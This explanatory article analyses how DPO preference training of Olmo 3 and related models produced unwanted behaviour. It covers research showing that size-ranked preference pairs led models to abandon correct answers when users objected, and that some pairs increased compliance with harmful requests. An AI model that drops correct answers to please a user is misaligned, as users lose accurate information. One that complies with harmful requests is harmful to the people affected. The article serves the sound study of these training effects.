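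*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a later 7B model with a different architecture, which Ai2 trained on the same preference data as Olmo 3 Instruct. Both models scored 6.7 on the 2024 AIME before this training, but afterward Olmo 3 scored 23.5 and Olmo Hybrid only 10.1. On AlpacaEval, Olmo Hybrid gained more, improving by 31 points to Olmo 3's 22. The two models had also learned from slightly different imitation data, and Olmo Hybrid's scores were sensitive to the software settings used to run it. Even so, a data set that works well for one model may not work as well for another of the same size.

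Other developers build their pairs differently or have no separate training stage for them. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using DPO for writing, instruction following and safety. A reward model scored sampled answers for the writing pairs, while people made and labelled the instruction-following pairs. A 2026 review in Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, lists the training stages of three recent reasoning models, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and MAI-Thinking-1. All the listed stages are forms of imitation or reinforcement learning, with no separate stage for preference pairs. These developers may still use comparisons, for example to train a reward model for the reinforcement learning.

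### Giving up correct answers

Preference training made Olmo 3 7B Instruct much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected. Blank and colleagues call this sycophantic agreement. They measured it with 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in their study answered correctly. After each answer, a simulated user objected with one of 11 remarks, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." They counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

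The saved copies of Olmo 3 show that the change happened during preference training, but at that stage the model was learning from three kinds of data at once. To find the cause, the researchers retrained the 7B model on parts of the data:

| Training after the first imitation stage | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
| DPO on all the data, then reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
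| DPO on size-ranked pairs only | 38.1% |
| DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| Imitation of the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on size-ranked pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The figure for size-ranked pairs comes from the paper's full results; its main text gives 35%. Either way, these pairs account for most of the change. Reversing them nearly eliminated the habit, but the student's accuracy on MMLU questions also fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because it often failed to give a readable choice.

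Qwen3-32B, the chosen source, abandons only 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-0.6B abandons 0.6%. The student's rate began close to Qwen3-32B's and ended far above it. Students also surpassed both of their sources in maths, but this trait was unwanted. The ratio formula for DPO explains how this can happen. The effect depends on the ratio between the two sources' rates, and Qwen3-32B abandons correct answers about 22 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, even though both do so rarely.

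To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more students on answers from different pairs of models in the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They compared each student's rate with

ln(chosen source's rate / rejected source's rate)

and found an R² of 0.76, which means that this one number accounted for 76% of the variation among students.

That figure depends heavily on one model. Qwen3-0.6B hardly ever gives in, so any pair that includes it has an extreme ratio. Six of the 16 pairings in the full results, counting the original one, include Qwen3-0.6B. Among the other ten, the ratio accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

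Size could also explain the results, because larger models usually give in more often. The two explanations make different predictions for only two pairs of models. Qwen3-14B gives in slightly less than Qwen3-4B, but preferring the 14B model's answers raised the student's rate to 24.5%, as the size explanation predicts. OLMo 2 32B gives in less than OLMo 2 7B, and preferring the 32B model's answers left the student at 11.9%, while preferring the 7B model's answers raised it to 17.9%, as the ratio predicts. The evidence that the habit passes from the sources to the student is strong, but the evidence for the exact formula is weaker.

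The effect isn't specific to DPO. Six other preference objectives, including two versions of APO, produced rates from 32.4% to 44.5%. The effect also appeared in another model, Tülu 3 8B, which gave in 11.4% of the time after imitation and 7.0% after its developers' DPO stage on judged pairs. When Blank and colleagues replaced the answers in those pairs with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

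The effect depends on the kind of objection. The 11 remarks never suggest another answer. When six other remarks named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training and 96.7% after it, though the first rate left almost no room for an increase. Tülu 3 gave in to these remarks 59.7% of the time after training on the size-ranked pairs, compared with 61.2% for its developers' version. The pairs therefore made the students more likely to doubt their answers when challenged, but not more likely to accept a wrong answer that a user proposes.

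### Pairs that look harmless

Nobody could have found this problem by reading the pairs. Only 4% of them are conversations with several turns, the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those, and none shows a model abandoning a correct answer. A reader would conclude that the data discourages sycophancy. When Blank and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each answer endorsed the user's opinion, chosen answers did so slightly less often than rejected ones. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a false belief, it was the chosen answer only 10.6% of the time.

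Removing suspicious examples barely reduced the sycophancy either. The researchers ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between the two answers, as represented inside the model, matched the change in the model's behaviour, then removed up to 60,000 of the highest-ranked pairs. In earlier work, dropping 30,000 pairs chosen by the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. The researchers also used another method to select the 25,000 size-ranked pairs predicted to increase sycophancy most. With Olmo's settings, training on these pairs produced no more sycophancy than training on 25,000 random ones.

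The habit seems to be spread thinly over the whole data set, and it grows with the amount of data. Students gave in 14.3% of the time after training on 10,000 size-ranked pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Their ability to rank the chosen answers above the rejected ones improved along a similar curve, so using fewer pairs would limit the intended learning too. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing source models with similar levels of sycophancy, but developers can match models only on habits that someone has measured.

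Other work on Olmo 3 suggests that the preference stage matters more for Instruct than for Think. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) compares earlier copies of each model with the finished one. On one measure of similarity to the finished model, the 7B Instruct model scored 0.46 after imitation and 0.92 after preference training, while the Think model had already reached 0.92 after imitation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) raises a related doubt about SmolLM3. At least five data sets from SmolLM3's earlier stages ranked above its pairs from the two Qwen3 models on a measure taken from Olmo 3's internal activity.

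### Harmful requests

Preference training also made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, such as those for dangerous instructions presented as part of a story. The interpretability company Goodfire traced part of this change to individual pairs in which the chosen answer went along with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it (Ai2, 2026). The underlying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), reports worse results after DPO on HarmBench and XSTest, two tests of how models handle unsafe requests.

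Olmo 3's own safety average was a weak warning sign. The 7B Instruct model's average rose slightly during preference training, from 89.5 to 89.9, although the 32B model's fell from 92.1 to 88.9.

Goodfire's method predicts which behaviours a set of pairs will strengthen before anyone trains on it, so it can reveal changes no one had thought to test for. For example, preference training made Olmo more willing to comply with a group of prompts asking for fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish.
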